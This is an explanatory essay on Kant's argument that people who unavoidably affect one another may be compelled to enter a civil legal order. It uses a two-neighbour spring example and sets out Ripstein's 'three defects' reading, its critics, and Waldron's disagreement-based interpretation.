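# Kant's claim that others may be compelled to enter a civil condition

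## What Kant claims and the terms he uses

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the Prussian philosopher best known for his ethics of duty, also developed a theory of law and the state. He held that people who cannot avoid affecting one another have a duty to live under common laws, and that they may force one another to do so. Someone who would rather answer only to his own judgment has no right to stay outside these laws, and his consent is not required.

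Kant made the claim mainly in the *Doctrine of Right*, published in 1797 as the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, and in a long footnote to his 1795 essay *Toward Perpetual Peace*. Scholars cite both by the volume and page of the Prussian Academy edition, so 6:256 means page 256 of volume 6. The *Doctrine of Right* is hard to follow, and Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, describe the manuscript sent to the printer as disordered and possibly mixed with earlier drafts. Kant's remarks on compulsion are scattered across several sections of the book, and he does not justify it on the same ground in each.

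Two neighbours, Anna and Bernd, draw on the same spring in a valley that no government reaches. In dry months there isn't enough water for both, and each sincerely believes that the larger share is theirs. Anna proposes a common judge whose rulings would bind them both and who could enforce them. Bernd refuses. He is not violent and has never taken more than he honestly thinks is his, but he will not let anyone else decide how much that is. Bernd is a holdout, which means a person, group or state that refuses to join a common legal order. The question is whether Anna may force him to join one.

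### Right and coercion

The German word *Recht* covers law, justice and rights, and translators usually render it as "right". Kant applies it only to people's outward conduct toward one another, regardless of their motives or what they hope to gain. In a trade, for example, right concerns whether both people are free in making the bargain, not whether the buyer profits. Guyer (2024), in *The Moral Foundation of Right*, describes right as a condition among embodied persons who live on a finite surface and cannot avoid interacting, in which each is as free to set their own ends as is compatible with the same freedom for everyone.

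Right in this sense brings with it a title to coerce. Kant argues for this briefly in *The Science of Right* (an older English name for the *Doctrine of Right*). A wrong hinders someone's freedom under a law that holds for all. Coercion also hinders freedom, but coercion that stops a wrong hinders a hindrance, and so it is consistent with everyone's freedom. Kant concludes that a right and a title to compel are the same thing. A creditor with a right to payment may therefore make the debtor pay without first getting him to feel the force of the obligation.

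A duty of right is one that others may enforce, whereas fulfilling a duty of virtue, such as the duty to be generous, is left to the person who has it. Capps and Rivers count the duty to enter a legal order as a duty of right, which people owe to one another and may coerce one another to fulfil.

On this derivation, coercion is rightful because it responds to a wrong, so coercion that responds to no wrong is itself a wrong, even when someone uses it to escape danger. Kant considers a shipwrecked man who, to save his own life, pushes another man off the plank keeping that man afloat. Criminal law cannot sensibly punish him, because no threat of punishment could have deterred him, but his act is still wrong because the other man had done him no harm. Anna therefore cannot justify forcing Bernd merely by pointing to how much she stands to lose in a drought. If she may force him, his refusal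 must already wrong her in some way.

### Innate and acquired, unilateral and omnilateral

Kant recognises a single innate right, which every person has from birth. It is the right to freedom, meaning independence from another's choice, so far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. It includes a right to one's own body and an equality under which nobody may bind me to more than I may bind him to in return. It also includes a presumption of innocence, because a person who has not yet done anything that affects rights has wronged nobody. Bernd has this innate right as much as Anna does. He is his own master and begins beyond reproach, which makes it harder to see how she could have a title to compel him.

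Other rights are acquired rights, which some act must establish. Property is the main case, and a claim under a contract is another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy* illustrates the difference between innate and acquired rights with an apple. Someone who snatches an apple from my hand interferes with my body, and innate right alone forbids that. Someone who picks an apple from my tree while I am miles away does nothing to my body, so he wrongs me only if the tree is mine in a sense that does not depend on my holding it. Similarly, innate right forbids Bernd to wrestle a full jug from Anna while she is carrying it, and no court is needed to establish that. But innate right does not establish her claim to half the spring's summer flow, which includes the water that runs while she sleeps.

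Suppose Anna builds a basin at the spring and announces that it is hers. If the announcement works, Bernd now has a duty that he did not have yesterday, to keep off the basin even when she is not using it. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, the legal philosopher Ripstein (2009) takes this to be a small case of the basic question of political authority, which is how one person's act can put somebody who had no part in it under a new obligation. He distinguishes this from the ordinary ways in which people get in each other's way. A collector who buys a rare stamp disappoints others who were saving for it, but they already had to leave the stamp alone when it belonged to the previous owner. Similarly, when Anna fills her jug, there is less water for Bernd, but he has no new duty.

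Kant holds that a unilateral will, the choice of one party, cannot by itself be a law for anyone else (6:263). Anna may still act without asking everybody first, since requiring that would make every use of a thing depend on every other person's consent. But her act binds others only if it is backed by an omnilateral will, the will of all as united by public institutions. In Ripstein's example, an inventor can forbid everyone else to copy an invention by registering it with a patent office. Registering it with a friend would not have this effect, because the friend has no more power than the inventor to change what other people are free to do.

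Anna's right to the basin is provisional until such institutions exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains provisional property as taking physical control of a thing with the intention of making it rightful property in a state. The right becomes conclusive when public law secures it. Kant disagrees here with John Locke, who holds that a man who has worked a piece of land owns it outright before any state exists. It also follows that anyone who seriously says "this is mine", meaning that others must keep off, appeals to a law that neither neighbour can make alone.

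### State of nature and civil condition

For Kant, the state of nature is any condition in which people affect one another without a common lawgiver, judge and enforcer. It need not be prehistoric or violent. Fulda (1997), in *Kants Postulat des Öffentlichen Rechts (RL § 42)*, a close study of the key paragraph, points out that Kant defines the condition by the absence of distributive justice, meaning a court that settles what belongs to whom and whose rulings take effect. People may deal fairly and respect one another's possessions without such a court. For example, Anna and Bernd could barter honestly and peacefully for thirty years and still be in a state of nature because they have no court of this kind.

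The state of nature does not have to lie in the past, either. Fulda argues that anyone who takes a disputed right into his own hands, when he could have left the decision to the competent court, is in the state of nature with respect to that dispute, even within a functioning state. If the state of nature lay only in the past, Kant's concept of it could not support a command to people alive today to leave it. On this wide use of the term, a person can be under law in most respects and outside it in one.

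The opposite is the civil condition, a shared legal order with public lawmaking, adjudication and enforcement. Kant also calls it a rightful condition. In lectures that Ripstein quotes, Kant told his students that to enter it is to stop seeking right by your own judgment, to let the legislator determine right and the judge apply it, and to surrender the power with which you could have forced the other party. He remarks in §41 of the *Doctrine of Right* that the civil condition contains no more duties between people than one can already conceive in the state of nature; it adds public legal form. Bernd already admits that he must leave his neighbour what is hers, and she wants no more from him than that. They disagree about how much is hers and about who is to settle it.

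### The passages

The earliest relevant text is the note at 8:349 in *Toward Perpetual Peace*. Kant writes that people generally assume I may treat a man as an enemy only after he has actively harmed me. He accepts this for people who already live under common law, since authorities with power over both of them give each the security he needs. Kant's readers call this security "assurance", meaning a guarantee that others will respect what is mine if I respect what is theirs. He rejects the assumption for a state of nature. There, a person next to me who lives under no law with me harms me merely by being in that condition, because it leaves me under constant threat. I may therefore require him to "enter into a state of common civil law or remove himself from my vicinity".

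So the complaint against the holdout is not about anything he has done, and he can move away instead of joining. Kant then postulates that all who can influence one another must belong to some civil constitution. He adds that influence in one direction is enough. If only one party can physically affect the other, and they share no common law, that already amounts to a state of war. If Bernd's land were above the spring and Anna's below it, the fact that she could not affect his water supply would not reassure her or excuse him.

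Two years later, in the corollary to §8 of the *Doctrine of Right* (6:256), Kant argued from property. If it must be possible to have an external thing as one's own, he reasoned, then a person must also be permitted to constrain anyone with whom he disputes the ownership of such a thing to enter a civil constitution with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this page for the point that the social contract is not voluntary. Kant gives the permission to an ordinary claimant and does not mention an existing government. The passage is the plainest statement of the licence to compel, but in one respect also the narrowest, because it ties the permission to a dispute about external things. If Anna and Bernd had no such dispute, §8 alone would not permit her to compel him.

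Kant gives the general command in §42 (6:307) and calls it the postulate of public right. A postulate is a proposition that practical reason has to presuppose. Fulda states this one in slightly simplified form: where you stand unavoidably side by side with others, you ought to leave the natural condition and pass over into a rightful one. The old Latin term for the idea, *exeundum*, was impersonal ("one must get out"), but Kant addresses a "you". This turns a permission into a duty that binds both sides, so Anna may demand a common judge from Bernd and also owes him one.

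Later in the same section, Kant says that nobody need wait for actual hostility, and that a person may use coercion against someone who already threatens him "by his nature". He then says that people who intend to be and to remain in lawless freedom do each other no wrong when they feud, since each treats the other as the other treats him. But they do wrong in the highest degree by wanting to remain in that condition (6:307–308). On this account, the wrong lies in Bernd's settled intention to stay without a judge, and it would exist even in a year when heavy rain gave both sides more water than they could use.

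By "by his nature" Kant does not mean that people are dangerous, although in §42 he mentions the human inclination to lord it over others. In §44 he argues that the need for public law does not come from experience of violence and would remain "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be" (6:312, in Ripstein's wording). His reason, which he extends to peoples and states in the same sentence, is that in a state of nature each has a right to do what seems right and good to him, without depending on anyone else's opinion. Two upright people with different opinions about a spring are therefore insecure against each other.

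These texts differ in their main ground for compulsion. In the 1795 note it is a standing threat, in §8 the possibility of property, and in §44 the clash of private judgments. The difference hardly matters for a violent holdout, since all three grounds apply to him, but it matters a great deal for Bernd, who is honest and peaceable. If the ground is danger, it is unclear what exactly he threatens, whereas his honesty is irrelevant to the ground in §44.

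### Hobbes and Locke

Kant was not the first to tell people to leave the state of nature. In a 1784 lecture quoted by Capps and Rivers, he complained that nobody had yet recognised the duty to join with others under public right as our most basic positive obligation, but he allowed that Hobbes and Rousseau "already had some thoughts about this". Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) had argued that people who want to stay alive, and who have good reason to be wary of each other, should submit to a sovereign with overwhelming power. This is a command of prudence, so it holds only for someone whose interests it serves. Hobbes thought that nobody was strong enough to be safe alone, but if he was mistaken about some powerful or remote holdout, his argument gives that person no reason to submit. Kant's argument does not depend on whether the holdout would gain, although Fulda observes that §42 can at first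 look like a wordy version of Hobbes's advice.

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1632–1704) held that people come under political power only by their own agreement, and that when some people unite, the rest keep the liberty they had before. On that view Bernd may decline, and Anna can set up a court with whoever is willing. Kant denies that Bernd keeps any such liberty. He does speak of an original contract, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, he means an idea of reason used to test laws, and no one ever signed it or needs to. The encyclopedia groups Hobbes with Locke because both argue from what each party gains by leaving the state of nature, while Kant argues from right.

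Ripstein gives a reason to think that neither benefit nor consent could justify compelling someone to enter a civil condition. A private association has only the powers its members give it, and no member has the power to bind outsiders, so the association can't bind them either. Nor may others force a person into an arrangement just because it would benefit him. The proposed judge might well leave Bernd with more water than he has now. Anna could use that to persuade him, but it would not entitle her to compel him. On Ripstein's reading, her entitlement comes from defects in the state of nature itself, which would exist even among people without any failings.

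### Before anyone is compelled

Kant's claim is thus conditional, and anyone who wants to rely on it has to show that the conditions hold in the case at hand, which means settling five questions.

- **Is refusing to join a wrong?** Coercion needs a wrong to answer. Bernd has taken nothing that he believes to be Anna's, so the wrong must lie in the refusal, and someone has to say what it consists in.
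- **Can the parties avoid each other?** The duty in §42 falls on people who unavoidably live side by side. If there is a second spring over the hill, Bernd may have another way of doing Anna no wrong.
- **Who may compel?** Section 8 seems to give the permission to any claimant. Yet Anna's decision to force Bernd is the choice of one party, the very thing that cannot be a law for him.
- **Into which order?** Anna has a particular judge in mind, perhaps her cousin. That Bernd must accept a common judge does not yet show that he must accept this one.
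- **Is the holdout already under law?** If Bernd belongs to a neighbouring commune with a working court that is open to Anna too, he may be refusing her judge without refusing law. And if a court already has authority over them both, Bernd's defiance is a matter for that court, and she has no state of nature to drag him out of.

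## Is refusing to join a wrong? Ripstein's answer

Ripstein argues in detail that Bernd's refusal is itself a wrong, in the chapter of *Force and Freedom* on the three defects. He argues that nobody in the valley can have a secure right to any external thing while the two neighbours have no common institutions, and that someone who insists on going without them keeps his neighbour from ever having such rights.

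Kant's own premises make this hard to show. Perhaps every theory of legitimate government implies that one may force people who share a territory to live under a state. But Hodgson (2010) points out in *Kant on Property Rights and the State* that Kant allows restrictions of a person's freedom only for the sake of freedom. Anna therefore has to show that two people who live side by side need a state to be free. Proving that courts make people safer or richer would not help her.

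Anna also cannot justify compelling Bernd simply by arguing that he ought to join. In *Authority and Coercion* (2004), Ripstein objects to a habit he traces to John Stuart Mill, of first working out what people ought to do and then asking whether it is acceptable to make them do it. Almost nobody accepts that one may force people to do what they ought just because something important is at stake. Bernd may be foolish or selfish to refuse a judge, but neither fault gives Anna a right to force him to appear before one.

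With the spring as the example, the argument in *Force and Freedom* runs as follows.

1. Anna and Bernd each have a right to be independent of the other's choice, and force between them is rightful only if it fits with that independence on both sides.
2. It must be possible for people to have usable things, such as water and land, as their own. Otherwise they would have to leave these things unused, or use them only as other people's purposes allowed.
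3. When Anna takes part of the spring for herself, her act alone gives Bernd no duty to keep off it.
4. Even if they knew which part belonged to whom, neither could rightfully enforce a claim to it without a guarantee that covers both.
5. Even with such a guarantee, general rules would not settle every case, and neither neighbour has to accept the other's reading of them.
6. So without common institutions, neither can have a conclusive right to any external thing.
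7. Only a public lawgiver, enforcer and judge, acting together, can change this.
8. By refusing such institutions to a neighbour he cannot avoid, Bernd holds her in a condition in which nobody's rights to things can hold, although such rights must be possible. This is the wrong.
9. Forcing him to join takes away nothing to which he has a right, and it secures his rights as well as hers. It is therefore consistent with his freedom.

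### One neighbour's act and the other's duty

Anna takes control of some of the water by building her basin, and she signals that she means to keep it by announcing that it is hers. Kant treats these as the first two stages of acquiring something. The third is appropriation, which he describes as the act of a general will that binds everyone to agree with her choice (6:258), so Anna cannot complete it alone.

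Ripstein compares the missing element to what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called power-conferring rules. These rules let private people change a legal situation, for example by making a contract, and Hart remarked that they let people act as small-scale legislatures. Property is an especially clear example because an owner makes law for others. Anna's taking something binds Bernd only if everyone, including Bernd, has given people the power to take things this way.

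Without a state, the neighbours could appeal to a custom or an old agreement, but neither explains why such a rule would bind Bernd. Suppose the valley has a custom that whoever builds a basin keeps it. Ripstein answers that if property is a convention, it binds those who take part in it, as the rules of a game bind the players, and that the custom's usefulness does not make Bernd a participant. Or suppose that the neighbours' great-grandparents owned the valley in common and agreed to divide it. Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf, two seventeenth-century theorists of natural law, justified private holdings in roughly this way. But this does not explain how the great-grandparents could bind Bernd, who was not a party to their agreement.

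A. John Simmons, a Lockean philosopher, sees no special difficulty here. In a passage Ripstein quotes, he lists harmless acts by which one person limits what others may do. Someone can make a will, practise her serve on a public tennis court, or register an invention at the patent office. She can buy the rare stamp other collectors were saving for, or lead a children's nature walk along trails people use to be alone. Simmons thinks taking an unowned thing is not very different.

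Ripstein replies that most of these acts could not take place in a state of nature. A patent needs a patent office. The tennis player uses a space that public rules have opened to her. The same rules forbid her to build a house on it and may limit how many games she can play in a row. A will needs someone who can keep others off the estate between the death and the heir's acceptance, and for Kant this must be a public body. The sale of the stamp imposes no new duty on the disappointed collectors. Nor does the nature walk impose one on the solitary walkers, who lose only a quiet morning.

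This deals with the examples, but a Lockean has a better answer. Ripstein allows that when a person moves to a new spot, others have to walk around her. He does not count this as a new duty, because their existing duty not to walk into people now applies in a different place. A Lockean could say that Bernd likewise always had a duty to leave alone whatever others have properly acquired, and that the basin is just one more thing it covers. But for that duty to exist beforehand, some rule must fix which acts count as proper acquisition, and for land several plausible rules conflict. Anna might take the spring by damming it, by fencing it, or by drawing from it every morning for a year. Somebody has to choose among these rules, and Bernd need not accept Anna's choice.

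### Why enforcement needs assurance

Now suppose everybody in the valley knows exactly who owns what. Anna has the basin and Bernd has an orchard. Ripstein argues that neither may enforce anything yet, because neither has assurance.

Ripstein bases his argument on three duties that Kant took from the Roman jurist Ulpian. The first is to be an honourable person, which for Kant means not making oneself a mere means for others. The second is to wrong nobody. These duties conflict if Bernd keeps away from the basin while Anna remains free to take his fruit, because he respects what is hers but lets his own things serve her purposes. Anna faces the same conflict. The third duty, as Kant rewrites it, resolves the conflict by requiring people who can't avoid associating with each other to enter a condition in which each can keep what is his. Until they do, neither has an enforceable duty to leave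 the other's things alone (6:256).

So if Bernd empties the basin and Anna comes to his house for the water, he may treat her visit as one private person using force against another, and rightfully resist it. She may resist him in the same way. But a title to coerce that the other side may rightfully resist can't belong to a set of laws that holds for both. Ripstein concludes that Locke's state of nature, in which owners enforce their own property rights, is impossible from the start.

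Kant's assurance problem differs from Hobbes's problem of who should perform first when each party fears that the other will cheat. Hobbes's problem is strategic, and good information about the other party might solve it. Anna could learn a lot about what Bernd is going to do from thirty years of honest barter, but she would still lack assurance in Kant's sense. His restraint would still depend on what he happens to want, and he could change his mind without breaking any duty that she may enforce. A neighbour who forgives every trespass out of sympathy doesn't provide assurance either, since nobody has a duty of right to be sympathetic or to assume that others are. Kant cites a Latin maxim that presumes everyone bad until he has given security to the contrary. On Ripstein's reading, the maxim keeps Anna's duties from depending on Bernd's character and does not reflect a low opinion of people.

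Assurance consists mainly in remedies, so it does not require that nobody ever steals. A right survives its violation, just as someone who promised to come at noon must still come if he is late. If Bernd drains the basin, Anna still has a right to the water or its value, and an authority that reliably restores it to her makes her right effective. Such an authority also deters people, because they no longer gain from wrongs, but Ripstein treats deterrence as secondary. He imagines a miner who follows a coal seam under his neighbour's land without knowing where he is. A threat can't guide the miner, because he does not realise that it applies to him, but the neighbour can still get a remedy.

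A private strongman cannot give this assurance, however well his threats work. If Anna buys guard dogs, Bernd may leave the basin alone, but he would be giving in to her. If he instead obeys a public authority that protects his orchard on the same terms, he serves nobody's private purposes.

Hodgson considers enforcement the fundamental problem in the state of nature. In his account, Anna makes Bernd unfree when she uses force to keep him from going where he has chosen to go, because her choice then takes priority over his. She does not make him unfree by standing where he would like to stand, or even by claiming the place, since he can pursue his ends everywhere else. Owning something requires excluding others by force, so ownership is compatible with Bernd's freedom only if the force comes from someone with the authority to use it.

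### Rules that do not apply themselves

Even with a guarantee, the neighbours can disagree about what it covers. Suppose they have agreed that each household may draw the water it needs, and Bernd then plants a second orchard. They may disagree about whether his household needs water for the new trees. They could add a rule about trees, but that rule would have doubtful cases too, and so would the next one. Kant argues in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that at some point a person simply has to judge whether a case falls under a rule. When Anna and Bernd judge differently, neither is bound by the other's judgment.

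Hodgson illustrates the point with abandoned land. A field is still mine if I leave it for five minutes, but Locke's theory of property does not determine whether it is still mine after a year, or after ten. Nor would any other theory as general as Locke's.

Not every quarrel raises this difficulty. The concept of a contract is enough to show that someone who is not a party to one has no standing to demand its performance. A man who denies that murder is forbidden raises no open question of right; he is merely dangerous, and others may stop him by force. Ripstein also distances himself from theorists such as Jeremy Waldron, who begin from the fact that people disagree about justice. The defect he identifies would exist even if Anna and Bernd had never disagreed, because their agreement would be a coincidence that gave neither a right.

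Promising each other to act in good faith would not help. If Bernd owed Anna only as much restraint as he sincerely believed he owed her, the size of her share would depend on his beliefs. This is why a contract legally means what a reasonable person would take it to mean, and why people who might injure others must take ordinary care, even when their personal best falls short of it. But in a valley with two inhabitants, only Anna and Bernd can say what a reasonable person would think. A court can decide this for both of them. The highest court's ruling is final because that court has public authority to decide, although it may still be mistaken.

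### Three branches, and neighbours without faults

Each defect requires its own branch of government. A legislature gives people the power to acquire things and so to bind one another, an executive enforces what they have acquired, and a judiciary settles how the law applies to a particular dispute. Kant compares the branches to the parts of a practical syllogism, with the law as the major premise, the means of giving effect to it as the minor premise, and the verdict as the conclusion. Montesquieu wanted to separate these powers to make them harder for officials to abuse, whereas Ripstein argues that all three are needed to cure the defects. If there are laws and courts but no enforcement, anyone who obeys a ruling is exposed to a neighbour who does not. Without a court, disputes stay open, and without a legislature, judges and constables impose their own will.

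Anna's original proposal has this last fault. She offered Bernd a judge who could enforce rulings but did not mention lawmaking. If that is the whole offer, he can object that he would only be exchanging her unilateral will for the judge's. This objection does not excuse him from entering a common legal order, but it is a good reason to doubt that she has proposed one.

Kant's claim in §44 that even good people would need public law holds for all three defects, because a saint who builds a basin still cannot make law for another saint. Ripstein cites earlier lectures on natural law in which Kant said that nobody is obliged by nature to enter civil society with another person, and that people would not need to if they all had the same insight into right and the same good will. Ripstein holds that the *Doctrine of Right* replaces this view. The change matters to Bernd because, under the earlier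 view, Anna's right to demand that he join came from ordinary human failings, so he could have tried to show that neither of them had any.

### "Wrong in the highest degree"

Kant says in §42 that people who intend to stay in lawless freedom do each other no wrong by feuding, yet do wrong in the highest degree. The three defects explain why this is not a contradiction. Suppose that neither Anna nor Bernd wants a judge, and that he empties her basin. He has not violated a right of hers to the water, because outside a civil condition she has no right that could exclude him. Ripstein says that such people commit no material wrong against each other. Their wrong is formal, because a will to remain in this condition is incompatible with anyone's having rights to external things. It is wrong in the highest degree, however little damage they do, because they reject the only condition in which there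 could be any rights to things, whereas a thief attacks one right and leaves the others intact.

Bernd wrongs Anna by refusing. Kant's remark that people wrong nobody in particular applies to those who agree in wanting no common law, but Anna has asked for one. Ripstein says that someone who resists this demand wrongs the person who makes it. Hodgson cites a passage in which Kant similarly says that someone ready for the civil condition may rightfully resist those who will not submit to it and who want to interfere with what he now possesses (6:257). A claimant therefore has to be ready to accept the same law for herself. If Anna wanted a judge for Bernd's claims but not for her own, she would have no more standing to complain than he has.

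The permission to compel that Kant gives in §8 follows almost directly, since Anna cannot have things as her own unless Bernd joins her under common institutions. Ripstein adds that her force is consistent with Bernd's freedom because it secures his rights. This differs from a similar-sounding argument he rejects elsewhere, that others might push Bernd into joining because secure property would be so good for him. Ripstein's own argument relies on the fact that Bernd gives up nothing he had a right to. Bernd keeps his body and his right to have things as his own, and loses only the practice of deciding for himself how much of the spring is his. He never had a right to that, since in deciding his own share he also decides Anna's. Ripstein writes that nobody could have a right "to be bound only by laws that he happens to agree with".

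The permission extends only to making Bernd enter a civil condition. As Hodgson observes, a person who commits a wrong does not lose his right to freedom. Some uses of force against him become consistent with that right, provided that whoever uses the force has the authority. Anna may not seize Bernd's orchard as a penalty for refusing, or make him work on her basin. Whether a private person has the authority even to force him into a civil condition is a separate question.

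### Is the argument circular?

The claim that Bernd loses nothing to which he has a right depends on a particular idea of freedom, which two critics attacked in a 2012 journal symposium on *Force and Freedom*. In the introduction, *Symposium on Ripstein's force and freedom*, Owen (2012) describes both as critics of the Kantian framework itself, unlike the other two contributors, who write from within it.

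In *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom*, Valentini argues that Ripstein's account of freedom is circular. On that account, all rights rest on the right to freedom, and freedom is independence of other people's will, which means being able to use one's own means for one's own purposes without hindrance from others. But one's own means are the means to which one has a right. The right to freedom is therefore a right to use whatever one has a right to, and it cannot determine what that is. In an example from Ripstein's book, Sam opens a shop next to John's and wins away his customers with lower prices. According to Ripstein, John's freedom is untouched. Valentini replies that this is true only if free exchange determines who is entitled to what, a view that John Rawls, for one, accepted only for markets that the state regulates.

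Valentini also finds the results odd. On this definition, a prisoner who deserves his sentence has lost no freedom, and rescuers who pull a kidnapper off his victim do not restrict the kidnapper's freedom. Yet Ripstein calls the rescue coercion, and he defines coercion as a limit on freedom. Valentini infers that he is also using a plainer notion, on which a person is free when he can use whatever he happens to have for any purpose he has. That notion gives sensible results about the kidnapper, but people's purposes conflict, so not everyone can have a right to freedom in this sense.

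Bernd could use this objection. Yesterday he was free, in the ordinary sense, to draw water as he saw fit, and under a common judge he will not be. Ripstein's claim that compulsion leaves Bernd's freedom intact depends on Bernd having had no right to stay out, which is the point in dispute.

In *Rights, Freedom, and Dependence*, Sangiovanni attacks a distinction that the answer to Simmons relies heavily on. Some acts, such as buying the rare stamp, merely change the context in which other people choose, while others subject people's wills to someone else's choice. Sangiovanni argues that nobody can draw this distinction without already having an account of rights, because an exercise of power subjects a person's will to someone else's choice only when it violates a right.

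Ripstein (2012), in *Form and Matter in Kantian Political Philosophy*, answers that the circle is only apparent and comes from a mistaken idea of what a Kantian right is. The critics had also complained that a theory this formal cannot determine anything definite about what people may do. He grants that Kantian rights are partly indeterminate but denies that this harms the account. The concession at least fits the rest of his argument, since neighbours would not need a court to fix their shares of a spring if the idea of freedom alone fixed them.

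In a more recent defence, *The Right to Freedom*, Love (2025) tries to answer the charge of circularity by distinguishing a moral conception of freedom from a moralised one. A moralised conception starts from non-interference and then narrows it with a separate list of rights. This is circular if freedom is supposed to justify those rights. On Love's account, Kant starts from each person's capacity to set ends, which gives her a right to direct her own will and nobody else's. Freedom is the condition in which others respect this right. A ban on assault does not protect the victim's freedom by reducing the attacker's, because he never had a right to direct her will.

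This works better for bodies than for external things such as springs. Love agrees that rights to external things have no fixed content until people settle it through institutions that represent all of them equally. Before there is any law, the right to freedom forbids Bernd to strike Anna, but it does not determine how much water he must leave her. The argument for compelling him can still hold, since it requires only that neither of them may fix the amount for the other. This is a bigger problem for the premise that people must be able to own things. If freedom is control over what is already one's own, a valley in which nobody could own anything would not deprive anyone of anything, and Bernd's refusal would not block any right that had to be possible.

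Hodgson has the better defence of that premise. He argues that if people could have only what they were physically holding, this would arbitrarily restrict the means available to them, and so undermine their ability to set and pursue ends of any kind. Private ownership would remedy this, he thinks, but so would common property, as long as explicit rules make everyone's use compatible. Bernd therefore can't escape the need for a common lawgiver by declaring that the spring belongs to everybody, because sharing the water requires one as much as dividing it does.

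Valentini would repair the theory by giving each person a right to a certain amount of freedom in the plain sense, with separate principles determining how much. Anna could then admit that she is restricting Bernd's freedom and argue that a common judge gives both a fair amount of it. This is a reasonable argument, but it relies on a standard of fairness that does not come from freedom alone. Valentini says she is assessing the theory, not its accuracy as a reading of Kant. Flikschuh does dispute the reading in *Innate right in Kant*, where she contests the view that Kant derived all other rights from the innate one. If she is right, the circle may be more of a problem for Ripstein's system than for Kant's.

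### Bodies and things

The argument so far concerns external things, and Ripstein does not extend it to bodily safety. He finds no direct argument from innate right to the creation of a civil condition. He writes that if people could not acquire rights to anything outside themselves, nobody would have standing to force anyone else into a civil condition.

This is because Anna's body differs from her basin in two ways. She did not have to do anything to make it hers, so she has never put Bernd under a new duty by acquiring it. It also goes wherever she goes, so she enforces her right to it by keeping others off. On Ripstein's account, if Bernd comes at her with a spade, she may defend herself before finding out whether he is really attacking, and in a state of nature she need not defer to anyone else on that question.

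Ripstein accepts that innate right is defective without law. Two people can each believe in good faith that the other is the aggressor, and nobody has the authority to decide who is right. It is also unclear whether a man wrongs a woman if he startles her at the edge of a cliff by shouting but never touches her. Somebody with a broken arm cannot claim damages, because damages consist of things, and nobody yet has conclusive title to any. A promise of mutual protection, or even of non-aggression, is a contract, so it is unenforceable too. These gaps make the right of self-defence imperfect but not provisional, since it permits force here and now without the backing of a public will.

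Bodily danger alone therefore permits Anna to defend herself, but it gives her no right to make Bernd enter a civil condition. Once a state exists, it must regulate violence between persons, according to Ripstein, because if everyone were the final judge of her own defence, anyone could resist a bailiff by claiming self-defence. But the state acquires this power through property and contract.

Suppose Bernd claims nothing that Anna claims, but practises archery across the path she walks on. She may take cover, or knock the bow out of his hands when he aims too near her. Under Ripstein's argument, she may not force him into a legal order just to make the path safer, but she may if they also dispute who owns it. Anyone who relies on Ripstein to justify compelling a holdout has to identify a claim, either to an external thing or under a contract, that the parties cannot hold securely without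 shared law.

Ripstein may not be able to stop there. He requires that rights form a consistent set under laws that hold for everyone, and he admits that rights of self-defence in a state of nature do not. If that inconsistency were itself a defect, the two people at the cliff would already need a judge. He would probably answer that defending one's body imposes no new duty on anyone, whereas claiming a distant basin does. This explains why Anna need not wait for a judge before she defends herself, but it explains less well why she may not insist on one after the danger has passed. Stopping there also sets Ripstein apart from Kant's note in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, which appears to treat the standing threat from a lawless neighbour as reason enough to make him join or leave.

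## Is disagreement or danger enough? Waldron and others

Ripstein's case against Bernd rests on the strong claim that neighbours without common institutions cannot have secure rights to external things at all. Other readers of Kant have thought that a simpler reason would be enough. Anna and Bernd disagree about the spring, and each can hurt the other. Perhaps one of these facts already entitles Anna to insist on a judge. The two facts need separate treatment, because honest people can disagree without meaning any harm, and a dangerous neighbour may know whose water he is taking.

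### The contested will

Waldron (1999), in *Kant's positivism*, starts from the fact that there are many of us and we disagree about justice. The chapter, in his book *The Dignity of Legislation*, revises a 1996 article, "Kant's Legal Positivism". His example is a man whose will leaves nothing to his surviving child. Some people in the community think he may do this, since the property was his to leave as he wished. Others think that once he is dead, his wishes matter less than the welfare of his dependants. A community can leave a dispute about the causes of the Punic Wars open forever, but it has to decide who gets the dead man's house. People may keep disagreeing about the will, as long as the community upholds one position.

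Legal positivism is the view that whether a rule is law depends on where it comes from and not on its merits. Joel Klein, in the Kant Yearbook's *Political Philosophy* (2021), describes Waldron's version as normative, because Waldron thinks people have a moral reason to want such law. In Klein's presentation, which largely follows Waldron, Kant's argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can share moral values and still disagree, in good faith, about which specific rules those values require.
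2. In a state of nature, each person acts on his own view of what is right. His claim to a thing is then only his "best effort to figure out – unilaterally – what he is entitled to", as Waldron put it in 1996.
3. On matters such as the house or the spring, people cannot all act on their own views without colliding, and good faith does not prevent the collision.
4. They therefore need a common way to settle such matters, one that leaves little to any individual's discretion.
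5. So each must give up interpreting and enforcing justice for himself and accept the positive law of a common lawgiver, even where he thinks it mistaken.

The last step is demanding, as Klein illustrates with Kant's discussion of a stolen horse that an innocent buyer acquires at a public market. Between private people, the original owner may take the horse back. But a court will let the buyer keep it if he followed the market's rules, and the owner can only sue the thief who sold it. Kant says that both verdicts are true, each from its own standpoint (6:297). So the owner has judged his private right correctly but must still give way. If Anna and Bernd had a court, either of them might have to give way about the spring even with a correct view of their private right.

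But the people in Waldron's example agree that the community needs a settlement, even though they disagree about the will. Bernd disputes that need, because he would rather leave the question of the spring unsettled and take his chances each summer. Waldron (2006) has an answer in *Kant's Theory of the State*. He takes Kant to deny that anyone may withhold consent from a state. On this reading, the state has a claim on people because some of their actions that would otherwise be illegitimate become legitimate under a framework of positive law. For example, a court officer could legitimately keep Anna away from the water by force, but Bernd cannot.

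Waldron also has to say whose disagreement counts. Estlund points out that some objections are crazy or vicious, and that nobody thinks political authority must accommodate them. Waldron accepts this and speaks only of disagreement that is reasonable or in good faith. Bernd easily qualifies. But if a holdout were less candid, somebody would have to decide whether his objection was sincere, and he and his neighbours might disagree about that too.

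Óscar Cubo, in the Revista de Estudios Kantianos (2020), finds a further difference between Waldron and Kant. He describes Waldron as a radical sceptic about theories of justice, whereas Kant holds that reason supplies a general criterion for telling right from wrong, whatever the local statutes say (6:229). But the argument does not need the scepticism. Two people can come into conflict over a question that has a correct answer if neither can convince the other of it. A Kantian can therefore keep the criterion and still accept that applying it privately leads to conflict.

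### What Ripstein rejects

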